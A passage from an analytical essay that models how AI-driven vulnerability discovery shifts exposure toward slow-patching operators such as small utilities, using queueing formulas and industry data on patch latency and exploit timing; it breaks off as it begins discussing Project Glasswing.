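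A water utility doesn't usually look for flaws at all, and relies on vendors to find them. Garfinkel and Dafoe treat everyone with an interest in patching as a single defender, so a flaw that a vendor finds counts as closed for the utility too. In practice the utility has to install the fix. If an operator installs a share *q* of the fixes, chosen at random, the formula becomes *A* × (1 − *qD*/*N*). With 100 flaws, the attacker is left with these numbers to use:

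| Flaws each side finds | Operator installs every fix | Operator installs half | Operator installs none |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9 | 9.5 | 10 |
| 50 | 25 | 37.5 | 50 |
| 90 | 9 | 49.5 | 90 |
| 100 | 0 | 50 | 100 |

The danger to an operator that installs every fix peaks halfway and then falls to zero, but the danger to one that installs half or fewer never falls, however much the two sides invest. The formula probably understates the danger to slower operators, because it assumes the attacker can't learn about a flaw by studying its fix.

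### When fixes arrive faster than staff can install them

Whether an operator installs most of its fixes depends on how many it receives and how many its staff can handle. Faghani (2026), in *When Discovery Outpaces Remediation*, treats the unfinished work as a queue. If *B* is the backlog of flaws that need fixing, *a* the rate at which new ones arrive and *r* the rate at which staff fix them, then

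d*B*/d*t* = *a* − *r*, where *r* = min(*B*, *μ*).

Here *μ* is the remediation capacity, and the second part just means that staff can't fix more than their capacity or more than there is to fix. AI multiplies the rate of discovery by a factor *k*. The backlog starts to grow without limit when *k* passes a critical value, which is the capacity divided by the arrival rate before AI:

*k*<sub>crit</sub> = *μ* / *a*<sub>0</sub>.

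A bank that can fix 300 flaws a month and receives 100 has a critical factor of 3. If discovery doubles, it receives 200 and still keeps up. A utility that can fix 12 and receives 10 has a critical factor of 1.2, so after a doubling its backlog grows by 8 a month. Before AI, both kept up with the flaws they received, and a survey about update policies wouldn't have shown that the utility had much less spare capacity.

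The utility has problems well before it reaches the critical factor. Fixes tend to arrive in bunches and some take much longer than others, so staff with little slack fall behind in busy weeks. *Dynamic Attack Surfaces* (Cosandal, Etcibasi and colleagues, 2026) uses a standard result for such queues, in which the average delay from joining the queue to completion is 1 / (*μ* − *a*). With a capacity (*μ*) of 12 and 10 arrivals (*a*) a month, a flaw takes half a month to fix on average. With 11 arrivals it takes a month, and with 11.5 it takes two. A 15% rise in work therefore quadruples the utility's delay, whereas the same rise would barely affect the bank.

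Giving both attackers and defenders better AI doesn't necessarily help defenders. In the model of Cosandal and colleagues, attackers gather around a flaw while it remains open, and the expected number of exploits stays finite only if defenders' discovery rate and spare patching capacity both exceed the attackers' growth rate. In their example, attackers grow at a rate of 0.15, discovery runs at 0.25 and spare patching capacity is 0.20, which gives 34 expected exploits per flaw. Doubling both sides' AI-assisted abilities raises spare patching capacity to 1.20 and discovery to 0.50, but attacker growth rises to 0.55. The expected number of exploits then becomes infinite because attacker growth exceeds the discovery rate.

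The number is infinite because rare flaws stay open for a very long time while attackers keep multiplying, so it is a warning about extreme cases more than a forecast. It stays finite in an alternative model by the same authors, in which attackers lose interest in a flaw over time. Still, *Organizational Security Resource Estimation via Vulnerability Queueing* (2026) cites earlier work that similarly concluded that breach rates can rise even when attackers and defenders adopt AI equally.

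A surge in discoveries may not last. Faghani models undiscovered flaws as a pool that new code refills and discovery drains. Faster discovery produces a surge at first, but once the pool is low, people can't keep finding flaws faster than programmers create them. Even so, a temporary surge can put an operator with little spare capacity behind for years. If the utility's arrivals double to 20 a month for a year, it ends the year with a backlog of 96. When arrivals fall back to 10, it can clear only 2 a month from the backlog, so catching up takes four years.

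Faghani also assumes that staff get worse at choosing what to fix first once findings exceed the number they can assess. With one setting of Faghani's formula, having twice as many findings as staff can handle halves the quality of their choices and doubles the exposure from each flaw in the backlog. Faghani chose the formula for its simplicity and didn't fit it to data, but a technician with 96 unread advisories would plausibly miss the urgent one.

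### Bugs and updates

The operator mostly installs updates, each of which can fix many flaws, rather than fixing flaws one at a time as the analysis above assumes. Pesoli and colleagues report that Mozilla credited Mythos with finding 271 of the bugs fixed in Firefox 150. Mozilla's programmers had to deal with each bug separately, but a utility that uses Firefox needed only one update, which the browser may have installed automatically.

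Suppose the utility runs 20 products and vendors update each one at most once a month, so it never receives more than 20 updates a month, however many flaws AI finds. Flaws turn up at random, and in an average month 10 of the products need an update. If the number of flaws doubles, the number of updates rises only to 15, because many of the additional flaws are in products that were going to get an update anyway. The utility can install only 12 updates a month, so it still falls behind, but by 3 a month rather than the 8 it would if updates had doubled too.

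The newest update to a program also usually includes the earlier fixes, so a technician who has missed three monthly updates can normally install just the latest. At 12 installations a month, the technician can update all 20 products in about seven weeks, even if each has a new update every month, so the backlog of 96 never builds up. I think this refutes the queue model's strongest claim, that an overloaded operator falls further and further behind, but leaves a weaker one, that its patch latency settles at a higher level.

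The weaker claim still matters, because each postponed update now leaves more flaws open. If AI doubles the number of fixes in an update, the technician's work stays the same, but attackers who compare the old and new versions have twice as many flaws to choose from until the technician installs it. Counting updates therefore measures the operator's work but not this added exposure, which is better measured by counting flaws.

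The number of updates could also rise faster than in the example. Vendors may issue emergency updates between their regular ones, or start updating products they had neglected for years. Operational technology is harder to update, since the maker of a pump controller may require customers to install intermediate versions first, each with its own shutdown. An organisation with mostly office software can therefore keep up much more easily than one with the same number of staff and a lot of machinery.

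Faghani's queue fits vendors better than operators, because a vendor's programmers have to fix bugs more or less one by one. Pesoli and colleagues argue that cheap discovery moves the bottleneck to the people who check reports, review fixes and prepare releases, especially in open-source projects, where AI tools can multiply reports without adding maintainers. AI also produces bad reports that someone has to read. A small maker of controllers could have the utility's problem of 12 against 10, and its customers would wait for updates even though they had plenty of time to install them.

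Faghani also simulated two remedies for overload, but the paper's abstract summarises the results misleadingly. The simulated network has 260 systems, most of them linked through a few hubs, and vulnerabilities are discovered at eight times the usual rate. In one scenario, automation doubles remediation capacity. In another, systems are segmented, or separated so that a break-in can't spread easily, which weakens the links between them by 60%. The abstract says that segmentation can limit the spread of compromise more effectively than faster remediation in networks of this kind. In the results table, however, automation lowers the risk score to 0.657, while segmentation lowers it only to 0.828. Using both lowers it to 0.623, only slightly better than automation alone.

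The simulation uses made-up data and gives no basis for treating a doubling of capacity as equivalent to a 60% cut in link strength. It also leaves out what either would cost. Faghani's results therefore don't show that segmentation works better than added capacity where an organisation can afford both. Segmentation could still be the better choice for a utility that can't hire a second technician but can take its controllers off the internet.

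### How long each flaw stays open

Delays in the queue lengthen patch latency, and with it the exposure window, max(0, *L* − *T*). Faghani uses nearly the same formula, with the time attackers need divided by the speed-up that AI gives them. For operators with patch latencies of 10 and 60 days, the windows are:

| Exploit appears | Window at 10-day operator | Window at 60-day operator | Absolute gap | Ratio |
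|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 days after disclosure | 0 days | 30 days | 30 days | – |
| 10 days after | 0 | 50 | 50 | – |
| 1 day after | 9 | 59 | 50 | 6.6 |
| On the day of disclosure | 10 | 60 | 50 | 6 |
| 30 days before | 40 | 90 | 50 | 2.3 |

Cutting the time to exploit from 30 days to 1 widens the gap in exposure between the slower and quicker operators from 30 days to 50. The gap stays at 50 days even if exploits arrive on or before the day of disclosure. The ratio of the slower operator's exposure to the quicker operator's is undefined while the quicker operator has no exposure, and then falls as both exposures get longer.

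An organisation's risk depends on how often attackers try as well as how many days it is exposed. If each exposed day carries a 1% chance of a break-in, an organisation exposed for 9 days has a 9% risk and one exposed for 59 days has a 45% risk. If cheaper attacks raise the daily chance to 5%, the risks become 37% and 95%, and the difference grows from 36 points to 58. At 20% a day, the risks are 87% and almost 100%, so the gap narrows only because almost every organisation is broken into.

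The formula leaves out the attacks that early fixes prevent, which is the main objection to considering only shorter exploit times. Murphy and Stone accept that trailing-edge organisations benefit indirectly when their suppliers use AI to fix flaws, once those fixes reach them. Every operator that installs an update gets this benefit, even if it has never heard of the flaw.

### When finding a flaw early helps a slow operator

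The two forces can be put on the same scale by comparing what happens to a flaw with and without early discovery. Suppose that, without AI, defenders would have missed the flaw, and attackers would have found it with probability *f*. They would then have used it as a zero-day for *Z* days before anyone noticed, and each operator would have taken a further *L* days to install the fix. The average exposure is

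*f* × (*Z* + *L*).

If a vendor's AI finds the flaw first, the vendor publishes a fix and attackers build an exploit from it *T* days later, so the exposure is *L* − *T*. Here *Z* is assumed to be the 312-day average from Bilge and Dumitraş, and *T* to be one day.

| Chance that attackers would have found the flaw | 10-day operator, no early fix | 10-day operator, early fix | 60-day operator, no early fix | 60-day operator, early fix |
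|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 3 days | 9 days | 4 days | 59 days |
| 5% | 16 | 9 | 19 | 59 |
| 20% | 64 | 9 | 74 | 59 |

Publishing a fix makes both operators worse off if the chance that attackers would otherwise have found the flaw is below about 3%. Flaws with a chance between about 3% and 16% are the clearest case in which AI discovery helps the bank, the faster operator, at the utility's expense. Above about 16%, both operators are better off, although at 20% the gap between them still grows from 10 days to 50.

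These thresholds assume that attackers build an exploit from every fix. If they build one from only one fix in ten, both thresholds fall to a tenth of their value, and the slow operator gains from the fix for any flaw that attackers had more than a 1.6% chance of finding. If AI makes exploits so cheap that attackers build one for nearly every fix, the thresholds stay close to their original values.

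Because attackers tend to save zero-days for valuable targets, a day of exposure to a zero-day is probably also less dangerous for a small utility than a day of exposure to a published flaw. If it is a tenth as dangerous, the utility's threshold rises from 16% to about 65%. But attackers save zero-days because these flaws are scarce. If AI makes them plentiful, small targets will start to face them too, and the utility will benefit more from early fixes.

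A model by Canann, described in *The Oracle's Gambit* (Landolt, Lorenz and colleagues, 2026), fits this reasoning. In the model, disclosure makes people better off only when zero-days are so cheap that attackers would strike even without it, and when enough users install the fix. Landolt and colleagues expect AI to make zero-days that cheap, but AI does not by itself lead more users to install fixes.

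### Would attackers have found the same flaws?

The answer depends heavily on *f*, which nobody has measured directly. Garfinkel and Dafoe recount an argument by the researcher Eric Rescorla that attackers rarely rediscover the flaws defenders find, so finding and fixing them does little good. They judged that the best evidence available in 2019 supported low rediscovery, though not conclusively. Most of that evidence came from human researchers. Attackers and defenders using AI might find the same flaws more often, because many people use similar tools on the same code.

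Several tests this year give some idea of how often attackers and defenders would find the same flaws. *HoF-Bench* (2026) covers 95 publicly recorded flaws that AI systems had found in real software. Together, ten cheaper models rediscovered most of them, but no single run found nearly as many. With each model, four runs found roughly 12 to 20 more of the flaws than one run did, and spreading the runs across several models found more still. An attacker who keeps searching can therefore find much of what an AI-equipped defender finds, without access to the best model.

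*How Much Does the Harness Matter, and for Whom?* (2026) found only modest overlap between two runs of the same model. Depending on the model, 35% to 83% of the flaws found in either run turned up in both. In *Benchmarking Mythos-Linked Bug Rediscovery* (2026), GPT-5.5 found two of six flaws linked to Mythos and Claude Opus 4.7 found one, even though the researchers told the models which file to search. Six flaws are too few for a reliable rate, and attackers now have stronger models than these.

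These tests put the overlap well above zero and well below 100% for a single search. They don't give a value for *f*, because that also depends on which software attackers search and for how long. Attackers will pay far more attention to a browser with hundreds of millions of users than to a pump controller that a few hundred utilities use. A fix to the controller is therefore more likely than a fix to the browser to reveal to attackers a flaw they would have missed, rather than remove one they would have found. The utility also patches the controller more slowly than the browser.

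*The False Allure of "Security by Obscurity"* (2026) is more favourable to public scrutiny. It models a game in which well-meaning and malicious searchers compete to find flaws. The results support the traditional view that open scrutiny improves security, and its authors expect AI to strengthen the case. But the model leaves out what happens after someone finds a flaw, which is when slow operators have trouble.

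The benefit of early discovery therefore outweighs the harm from faster exploitation only if attackers were fairly likely to find the flaws anyway, vendors remove flaws faster than new code adds them, and operators install fixes before attackers have turned many of them into exploits. The harm is greater if AI mostly uncovers flaws that would have stayed hidden, attackers can turn most fixes into exploits within days, and small operators take months to install each update. Both outcomes can occur at once for different products at the same site.

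The benefit is largest where the operator has nothing to install. If a vendor uses AI to remove a flaw before releasing the program, attackers have no published fix to study, and the bank and the utility are equally safe from that flaw. Software that updates itself offers nearly the same benefit. An operator whose browser installs each fix within a day is not exposed even to an exploit that arrives a day after disclosure, however many security staff it employs.

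## Measured patching times and attack times

The worked examples have used a bank that installs fixes in 5 or 10 days and a utility that takes 60. Several security companies have measured real patching times, and others record how soon attackers use new flaws. The typical patching times measured range from 9 days to nearly six months, mostly because the companies looked at different machines and counted in different ways.

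### How researchers time a patch

Only the operator knows for certain when it installed a fix, so researchers check repeatedly for the flaw and note when it disappears. Bitsight, which rates organisations' security, does this by scanning the whole internet. *A Global View of the CISA KEV Catalog* (Edwards, 2024) used Bitsight's scans of more than a million organisations, most of which had presumably never hired the company. External scans reach only machines that face the internet, so they miss systems such as the browser on an office laptop or a pump controller on a private network.

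Vulnerability-management software runs on an organisation's machines or scans its network from the inside, and records when each flaw appears and when it is gone. The companies that sell this software pool the records, known as telemetry, and publish the results. Their data cover laptops as well as servers, but only at organisations that pay for the service.

Both methods usually measure from when a scan first detects the flaw, whereas patch latency is measured from when the vendor releases the fix. For example, Bitsight couldn't detect one old flaw in Microsoft's Exchange mail server until September 2023, so a server that had gone unpatched for years looked like a new case. Scans can also make an operator look worse than it is, because they may still count a machine as vulnerable when staff have protected it without patching it.

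The choice of average matters just as much. Suppose ten machines have the same flaw. Staff install the fix on days 3, 5, 7, 10, 14, 40, 90 and 200, and two machines are still open after a year. A survival curve shows the share still open at each point. Here it reaches 50% on day 14, 40% on day 40 and 20% on day 200, where it stays. The day on which it reaches 50% is the half-life, a median that keeps the unfixed machines in the count. Published averages often cover completed fixes only, and those improve if staff give up after day 14:

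| | Staff fix eight of ten | Staff give up after day 14 |
|---|---|---|
| Mean of completed fixes | 46 days | 8 days |
| Median of completed fixes | 12 days | 7 days |
| Half-life of all ten | 14 days | 14 days |
| Still open after a year | 20% | 50% |

Giving up makes the mean patching time almost six times shorter but leaves three more machines unpatched. A mean for all ten machines can't be calculated until somebody patches the last two. If that happened on day 365, the mean would be 110 days, and it would rise with every further day of delay.

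Machines also drop out of view before anyone knows what happened to them. Edwards handles this with the Kaplan–Meier method, from medical statistics, where patients leave a study before it ends. At each fix, the method multiplies the share still open by

1 − *d*/*n*,

where *n* is the number of machines still open and in view, and *d* is the number that staff fix at that moment. In the example, suppose two of the five remaining machines vanish on day 30. The fix on day 40 then closes one of the three left in view, so the share still open is 50% × 2/3, or 33%. Treating the vanished machines as fixed would give 20%, and treating them as open would give 40%. The method is only right if the vanished machines would have fared like the rest.

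Companies sometimes report a half-life as an average. Kenna Security (2020), announcing a study of 9 million machines, said its customers patched Windows flaws "within 36 days on average". The study, Cyentia Institute's *Prioritization to Prediction, Vol. 5*, gives 36 days as the half-life, which means half of the flaws were still open then.

### The newest patching figures

Most recent studies track the flaws in the Known Exploited Vulnerabilities catalogue, which the US agency CISA has kept since November 2021. CISA adds a flaw if it has a CVE record, there is evidence that attackers are trying to use it, and operators can do something about it. Federal agencies must fix listed flaws by a deadline, and many other organisations use the list to decide what to fix first.

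The 2026 Data Breach Investigations Report from Verizon, the telecoms company, covers more than 13,000 organisations. According to CyberScoop, these organisations fully fixed only 26% of listed flaws in 2025, down from 38% the year before, and the median time to a complete fix rose from 32 days to 43. The median organisation also had more listed flaws to fix. It had previously faced 11, and Tenable's *Key findings from the Verizon DBIR 2026* (2026) puts the increase at nearly 50%.

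AI may not be the explanation. Help Net Security's *Verizon DBIR* (2026) notes that the data predate the explosion in AI-assisted research by attackers. Verizon's *Vulnerability exploitation top breach entry point, 2026 industry-wide DBIR finds* (2026) nevertheless describes AI as speeding up attacks "from months to hours". It also reports that 31% of breaches began with a software flaw, up from 20% in the previous edition. runZero, which sells tools for tracking machines, points out that patching could not have prevented the other 69%.

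Qualys, which sells vulnerability-management software, supplied Verizon with over a billion records from more than 10,000 organisations. Each record is one flaw on one machine, so a flaw on 400 laptops produces 400 records. Qualys' *The Broken Physics of Remediation* (2026) gives the share still open at intervals after CISA listed the flaw:

| Year | Records | Open after 7 days | After 28 days | After 91 days | After 364 days |
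|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 69 million | 62% | 45% | 32% | 18% |
| 2023 | 121 million | 71% | 35% | 19% | 7% |
| 2024 | 296 million | 60% | 27% | 15% | 5% |
| 2025 | 527 million | 68% | 35% | 21% | 9% |

Customers did worse in 2025 than in 2024 at every interval, and roughly as badly as in 2023. The last column is the least certain, because Qualys had less time to follow flaws that CISA listed late in the year.

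Qualys also reports a median of 9 days from detection to closure, far below Verizon's 43, probably because Qualys timed each machine, whereas Verizon timed how long an organisation took to remove a flaw completely. If staff fix 90 laptops within a week and the last ten after six weeks, the median laptop takes less than a week but the organisation takes 42 days, and an attacker may need only one of those last ten.

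Qualys' mean time to closure fell from 32 days in 2024 to 23.6 in 2025, even though the survival curve got worse. Qualys concludes that organisations worked faster on the flaws they did fix. But the mean leaves out 47 million records that were still open, more than four times as many as in 2024. The mean would also have fallen if organisations had left more of the difficult machines unfixed, as in the example of the ten machines.

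Writing for Qualys, Abbasi (2026) argues in *Inside the 2026 Verizon DBIR* that patching by hand has reached a limit that incremental investment in staff, tools or process cannot overcome. Customers closed only 36% to 42% of records within a week of detection in each of the four years. Verizon's report suggests this could be a "speed of light" for patching, and runZero quotes the passage approvingly.

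The rest of the data doesn't fit a fixed limit well. Between 2022 and 2024 the number of records more than quadrupled, yet the share still open after 28 days fell from 45% to 27%. In 2025, customers closed 68% more records than in 2024, but the total grew by 78%, so they fell behind even though their capacity was still growing. Records are also a poor measure of work, since one automatic update can close thousands of them. The first-week figure is an average across customers, so some must do much better. Qualys sells the automated patching that Abbasi recommends, which is another reason to be careful with the claim. The figures do show that most machines are still unpatched after a week, so an exploit that appears within days will have plenty of targets.

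Bitsight's data shows much slower patching. Edwards found that 35% of organisations had at least one listed flaw on an internet-facing machine in 2023. Half of those flaws were still open after 174 days, and organisations fixed only about 40% by CISA's deadline. Half of the flaws not on the list were still open after 621 days. These figures aren't directly comparable with Qualys' 9 days, because they cover different years and Edwards included unfixed flaws. Bitsight also looked mainly at servers and network equipment, and could detect only about a fifth of the listed flaws. Even so, a gap this large may partly reflect the difference between organisations that pay for patching software and those that don't.

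### How soon attackers arrive

Mandiant, Google's incident-response business, publishes the best-known series on time to exploit. Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds* gives a mean of 63 days for 2018, −1 for 2024 and an estimated −7 for 2025, and Google Cloud's *M-Trends 2026* (2026) confirms the last figure. The mean fell by 70 days, 64 of them by 2024, before AI agents were much good at building exploits. Mandiant concluded that 2025 was not a year in which breaches resulted directly from AI. Greater use of zero-days may explain more of the fall than AI does. The three flaws Mandiant's investigators saw most often in 2025 were all zero-days in business software.

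A few very early attacks can pull the mean below zero even if attackers usually strike after a fix exists. Attackers used one Windows flaw in Qualys' data 182 days before its disclosure. If they used nine other flaws ten days after disclosure, the mean for all ten would still be about −9 days. Mandiant also seems to count from the release of a fix rather than from public disclosure, so its series doesn't quite match the time to exploit in the exposure-window formula.

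*State of Exploitation 2026* (Garrity, 2026), from VulnCheck, which sells data on exploited flaws, counted 884 flaws with a first sign of exploitation in 2025. Attackers had used 29% of them by the day the CVE record appeared, up from 23.6% in 2024. *State of Exploitation 1H 2026* (VulnCheck, 2026) adds 495 flaws from the first half of 2026, and the share fell back to 23.4%. Over the same period, the median time from publication to first known use fell from 120 days to 80.

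By VulnCheck's counts, attackers used about 38% of the flaws before publication or within a month after it in 2025, and 39% in early 2026. The total barely changed because use before publication became less common while use in the following month became more common. The median time to attack fell because attackers started using fewer old flaws, or started using them sooner.

The spread of attack times is more useful to an operator than either average. In early 2026, attackers first used 61% of the flaws more than a month after publication, and 30% more than a year after. If fixes were available at publication, an operator that always patched within a month would have been ahead of the first known attack on about twice as many flaws as one that took a year. Patching speed therefore still makes a large difference, despite the negative mean in Mandiant's series.

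VulnCheck's dates have weaknesses too. Garrity told Infosecurity Magazine, in *Zero-Day Exploits Surge, Nearly 30% of Flaws Attacked Before Disclosure*, that treating the CVE publication date as the moment of disclosure is a simplification. Edwards describes a flaw in the Chrome browser that the vendor disclosed on 28 October 2021, almost four weeks before its CVE record appeared. An attack in early November would have counted as coming before publication, although users could already install the fix. The dates can also make attackers look slower than they were, because researchers may notice an attack long after it began.

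Both series also cover only the minority of flaws that attackers are known to have used. In the first half of 2026, VulnCheck added 1.4 exploited flaws for every 100 new CVE records, down from 2.7 in late 2023. New records rose 45% on the previous six months, but exploited flaws rose only 10%. Attackers had used 14 of 1,061 flaws found with AI help, or 1.3%, about the general rate. VulnCheck takes this as a sign that the danger has been overhyped. But many of these flaws became public only months ago, and most first attacks come more than a month after a flaw becomes public. The counts are consistent with a modest effect so far but provide little evidence about the next two years.

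Serious flaws may be different. Rapid7 (2026), another security company, counted 146 newly disclosed flaws of high or critical severity that attackers used in 2025, up from 71 in 2024. In Axios' *AI is breaking cybersecurity's patch playbook*, a researcher at the security firm Dream describes an attacker who built a working exploit nine hours after a flaw was disclosed and used it against government bodies. Even the bank that patches in 5 days would have been vulnerable to that attack.

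Qualys compared attack and patching times for 52 listed flaws. Attackers used half of them before disclosure, and for 88% the average organisation took longer to fix the flaw than attackers took to use it. Qualys included only flaws with a complete attack history. These were probably high-profile, so the 88% is likely to be too high for listed flaws in general. In one case, operators had 71 days' warning before anyone attacked a flaw in WebLogic, Oracle's application server, but the average organisation took 242 days to fix it. Slow patching rather than faster exploits caused those roughly 170 days of exposure.

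### Choosing what to fix first

Operators that can't install every patch promptly usually use CISA's list to decide which to install first. Cyentia Institute's *Prioritization to Prediction, Vol. 9* calculated that keeping up with the list would mean fixing about 1.5% of an organisation's flaws a month, a tenth of the 15% that a typical organisation could fix.

Yet the organisations in Verizon's study completely fixed only a quarter of listed flaws. The two studies cover different years and organisations, but patching capacity is also less flexible than a single percentage suggests. A technician who can update 200 laptops in an afternoon, with time to spare, may still have to wait three weeks for permission to restart the firewall.

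One criticism of CISA's list is that it leaves too much out. The Cyentia Institute found that 94% of flaws with reliable evidence of exploitation were missing from it. In early 2026, VulnCheck's decoy servers recorded attacks on 61 flaws, of which CISA had listed only 12. VulnCheck publishes a rival list, so it has an interest in showing gaps in CISA's, but the Cyentia Institute's result supports the same criticism.

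The omissions may matter more to small organisations. CISA compiles the list with federal agencies in mind, and Edwards suspects that it leaves out flaws unlikely to affect them. A third of the exploited flaws that VulnCheck added in early 2026 were in content management systems, the software used to run websites, and mainly in WordPress plug-ins. A charity that patches every flaw on CISA's list could still miss one in the plug-in that runs its donations page.

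Others think the list includes too many flaws, or at least doesn't rank them enough. runZero argues that listed flaws are not equally dangerous and that operators have to choose among them. CISA has moved some way towards this view. A directive issued this year, BOD 26-04, tells agencies to rank flaws by risk and fix the most dangerous within as little as three days. An agency with staff on call may manage this, but a utility with one technician probably could not keep it up for long.

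Jen Easterly, who used to run CISA, argues in Axios that operators of widely used, internet-facing products have less and less time to wait for confirmed attacks before acting. She is probably right about firewalls. But Microsoft alone released more than 600 fixes in a single month this year, and an operator that treated each as urgent could not prioritise among them. The sensible approach for the utility is to let software update itself where it can and use the list for equipment that somebody has to update by hand.

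### Small firms that patch quickly

An early study, Cyentia Institute's *Prioritization to Prediction, Vol. 3*, drew on nearly 300 users of Kenna Security's software. It found that the typical organisation could fix about one flaw in ten, whatever its size or complexity. Larger organisations had more flaws but fixed roughly the same share of them. The median fix took 100 days, and a quarter of flaws stayed open for more than a year.

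Edwards used a much broader sample and found that organisations with more employees fixed listed flaws faster. Large organisations were also far more likely to have a listed flaw, because they run more machines. The probability was about 85% among those with 50,000 staff or more.

Intruder, a British company that scans networks for small and medium-sized businesses, got the opposite result. SecurityBrief UK's *Small businesses faster at fixing cyber flaws as AI risk grows* (2025) reports that Intruder's customers with up to 50 staff fixed critical flaws in 14 days on average, while those with 51 to 2,000 staff took 17. Overall, customers fixed 89% of critical flaws within 30 days. Intruder says bigger companies are slower because they require more approvals and tests. This is plausible, since a 20-person firm whose technical director sees an alert can install the fix that evening.

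The result is good evidence that being small doesn't by itself make a firm slow to patch. It is weaker evidence about organisations below the cyber poverty line, because many of the small firms in Intruder's sample seem to employ programmers. They are probably unlike the firm whose office manager DSIT's interviewers reached by telephone. Software companies were the fastest sector at 13 days, and financial services came second at 22. If every sector other than software took at least 22 days, the overall average could be 17 or less only if software companies accounted for more than half of the fixes. This assumes that all the averages cover the same flaws.

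Any business that pays for scanning has decided that flaws matter, found the money and arranged for someone to read the results. Organisations below the line tend not to have done these things. Check Point, which sells security products, says that 30% of utilities close critical exposures in under an hour. That figure presumably describes its customers, and it is hard to reconcile with the default passwords that EPA inspectors found at American water systems.

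The big datasets have the same bias, except that the customers are larger. Kenna's 9 million machines belonged to about 450 organisations, an average of 20,000 each. Most of the world's 100 largest companies subscribe to Qualys. A utility with 20 computers would barely affect the totals even if it took part. Changes in the customer base can also look like changes in performance. Qualys attributes some of the differences between its early years' results to the mature organisations that dominated its data at first.

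Bitsight's scans avoid most of this problem because organisations don't have to subscribe to be scanned. The scans still miss organisations with no internet-facing systems of their own, and a pump controller found on a cellular modem may not be traceable to the utility that owns it. Published patching times therefore probably understate how long organisations below the line take to patch, and no dataset allows a good estimate of the difference.

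### Hospitals, schools, utilities and government

In Edwards' data, education and government had many exposed flaws and fixed them slowly. Edwards describes education as often stuck below the security poverty line, and found that a 2012 flaw in the web language PHP was still unusually common there. Non-profits were also slow to fix flaws. Technology companies had many exposed flaws too, but typically fixed them in 93 days, according to Help Net Security's *Critical vulnerabilities take 4.5 months on average to remediate*.

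Federal agencies patch faster than the government sector as a whole. They fixed 53.6% of critical flaws that had a one-week deadline in time, while other organisations fixed 34.2%. The deadline binds only federal agencies, which may explain the difference, but they also tend to have more money and staff than town councils.

There is less evidence on utilities. Tenable, which makes vulnerability-scanning software, tracked how long organisations took to fix one firewall flaw that spies had used in 2024. The education, energy and utilities, and shipping and transport sectors took longest. Government bodies averaged 116 days, though CISA had given federal agencies seven days. One flaw isn't enough to rank whole sectors, since the result depends on which of them used that firewall and how, but education and government were slow here too.

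The evidence on healthcare is less clear. In the Cyentia Institute's earlier study, healthcare took five times longer than the leading industries to close flaws, while Bitsight found it about average. Both results could be right if hospitals keep the websites and remote-access servers that an outside scan can see reasonably up to date but fall behind on internal machines. Healthcare could also be five times slower than the leading industries and still be close to average. Neither study gives separate figures for infusion pumps or scanners, which the earlier evidence on hospitals suggests are the most worrying devices.

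### Automatic updates and planned downtime

Differences between kinds of equipment are larger and more consistent. In the Cyentia Institute's fifth volume, the half-life of a flaw was 36 days on Windows machines and 369 days on network appliances, which Kenna Security says include routers, printers and internet-connected devices. Staff fixed flaws about ten times as fast on Windows machines, even though those machines had over 30 times as many, with a median of 119 a month against 3.6 for the appliances. The Cyentia Institute reports elsewhere that only about 15% of flaws on Windows and Mac computers remained after a year.

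Kenna Security credits Microsoft's steady schedule of automated patches for the faster patching of its products. In the third volume, flaws in Microsoft products reached their half-life 15 times sooner than flaws in products from Oracle, HP and IBM. These comparisons aren't experiments, and the products differ in other ways too, since restarting a database can stop a whole company working while restarting a laptop inconveniences one person. Still, if the amount of work were the main obstacle, Windows should have been the slowest to be patched.

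The newer Qualys data show the same split. Half of the flaws on laptops and other office machines were usually gone within 14 days, even when a single flaw produced more than 12 million records. Median times for servers and network equipment were much longer: 116 days for a flaw in Veeam's backup software, 125 for the one in WebLogic, and 232 for one in the system that runs many Cisco routers. Qualys attributes the longer times to fixed maintenance windows, limits on downtime and updates that staff install by hand.

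Tenable found that more than half of the affected machines remained unpatched in nearly every product category it examined. Remote monitoring and management software, which contractors commonly use to look after small firms' computers, had the third-worst record. One contractor's delay could therefore expose dozens of clients who don't know the software exists.

None of these studies has a separate figure for pump controllers or medical devices. Network appliances are the nearest comparison, because they also often run specialised software and do work that staff can't easily interrupt. A year is therefore a better first guess for a controller than a month, and may still be too short where an update requires a shutdown. Automatic updates could shorten the delay, but they are riskier for a controller than for a browser because a failed update could stop the water supply.

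### Size, sector or equipment

The studies can be lined up by how far apart they put the faster and slower groups:

| Characteristic | Study | Faster group | Slower group | Slower ÷ faster |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Size | Intruder | up to 50 staff, 14 days | 51–2,000 staff, 17 days | 1.2 |
| Sector | Bitsight | technology, 93 days | all sectors, 174 days | 1.9 |
| Sector | Cyentia Institute, vol. 3 | leading industries | healthcare | 5 |
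| Equipment | Cyentia Institute, vol. 5 | Windows, 36 days | network appliances, 369 days | 10 |
| Equipment | Qualys | office machines, under 14 days | Cisco routers, 232 days | over 16 |

In the available data, equipment type is the best predictor of slow patching, followed by sector and then organisation size. Studies conflict on whether larger organisations patch faster or slower. Some of the sector effect is probably due to equipment, since hospitals and utilities own many devices that are hard to restart.

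The place of organisation size in this ranking is very uncertain, because no study compares organisations of different sizes that run the same equipment in the same sector, and the smallest and poorest ones are largely missing from the data. With better data, having nobody to install updates might prove to matter as much as owning a router.

The gap between rich and poor organisations should also depend on the type of equipment. It should be small for browsers and laptops, which mostly update themselves whoever owns them. Large organisations are also slow to update routers, servers and controllers, as Qualys' customers show. But a bank that waits eight months to update a router can pay people to restrict access to it and watch for intruders in the meantime, while the utility's technician has little time for this because they also look after the pumps.

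## Project Glasswing as a natural experiment on vendors

Patching times start when a vendor releases a fix, so they leave out the vendor's earlier work. That work grew suddenly in April 2026, when Anthropic gave a few large vendors a model that was much better at finding flaws than any on public sale. Most other vendors did not have access to it. Comparing the two groups gives some idea of whether AI discovery overwhelms vendors and whether attackers benefit from the flaws it makes public.

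Project Glasswing began on 7 April with twelve partners, including Anthropic, Microsoft, Google, Apple, Cisco and the Linux Foundation, a non-profit that supports open-source projects. They could use the model, Claude Mythos Preview, for defensive work on their own and open-source software. IBM joined in May. Anthropic also gave access to more than 40 organisations it didn't name, and to about 150 more in June.

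### How the comparison works

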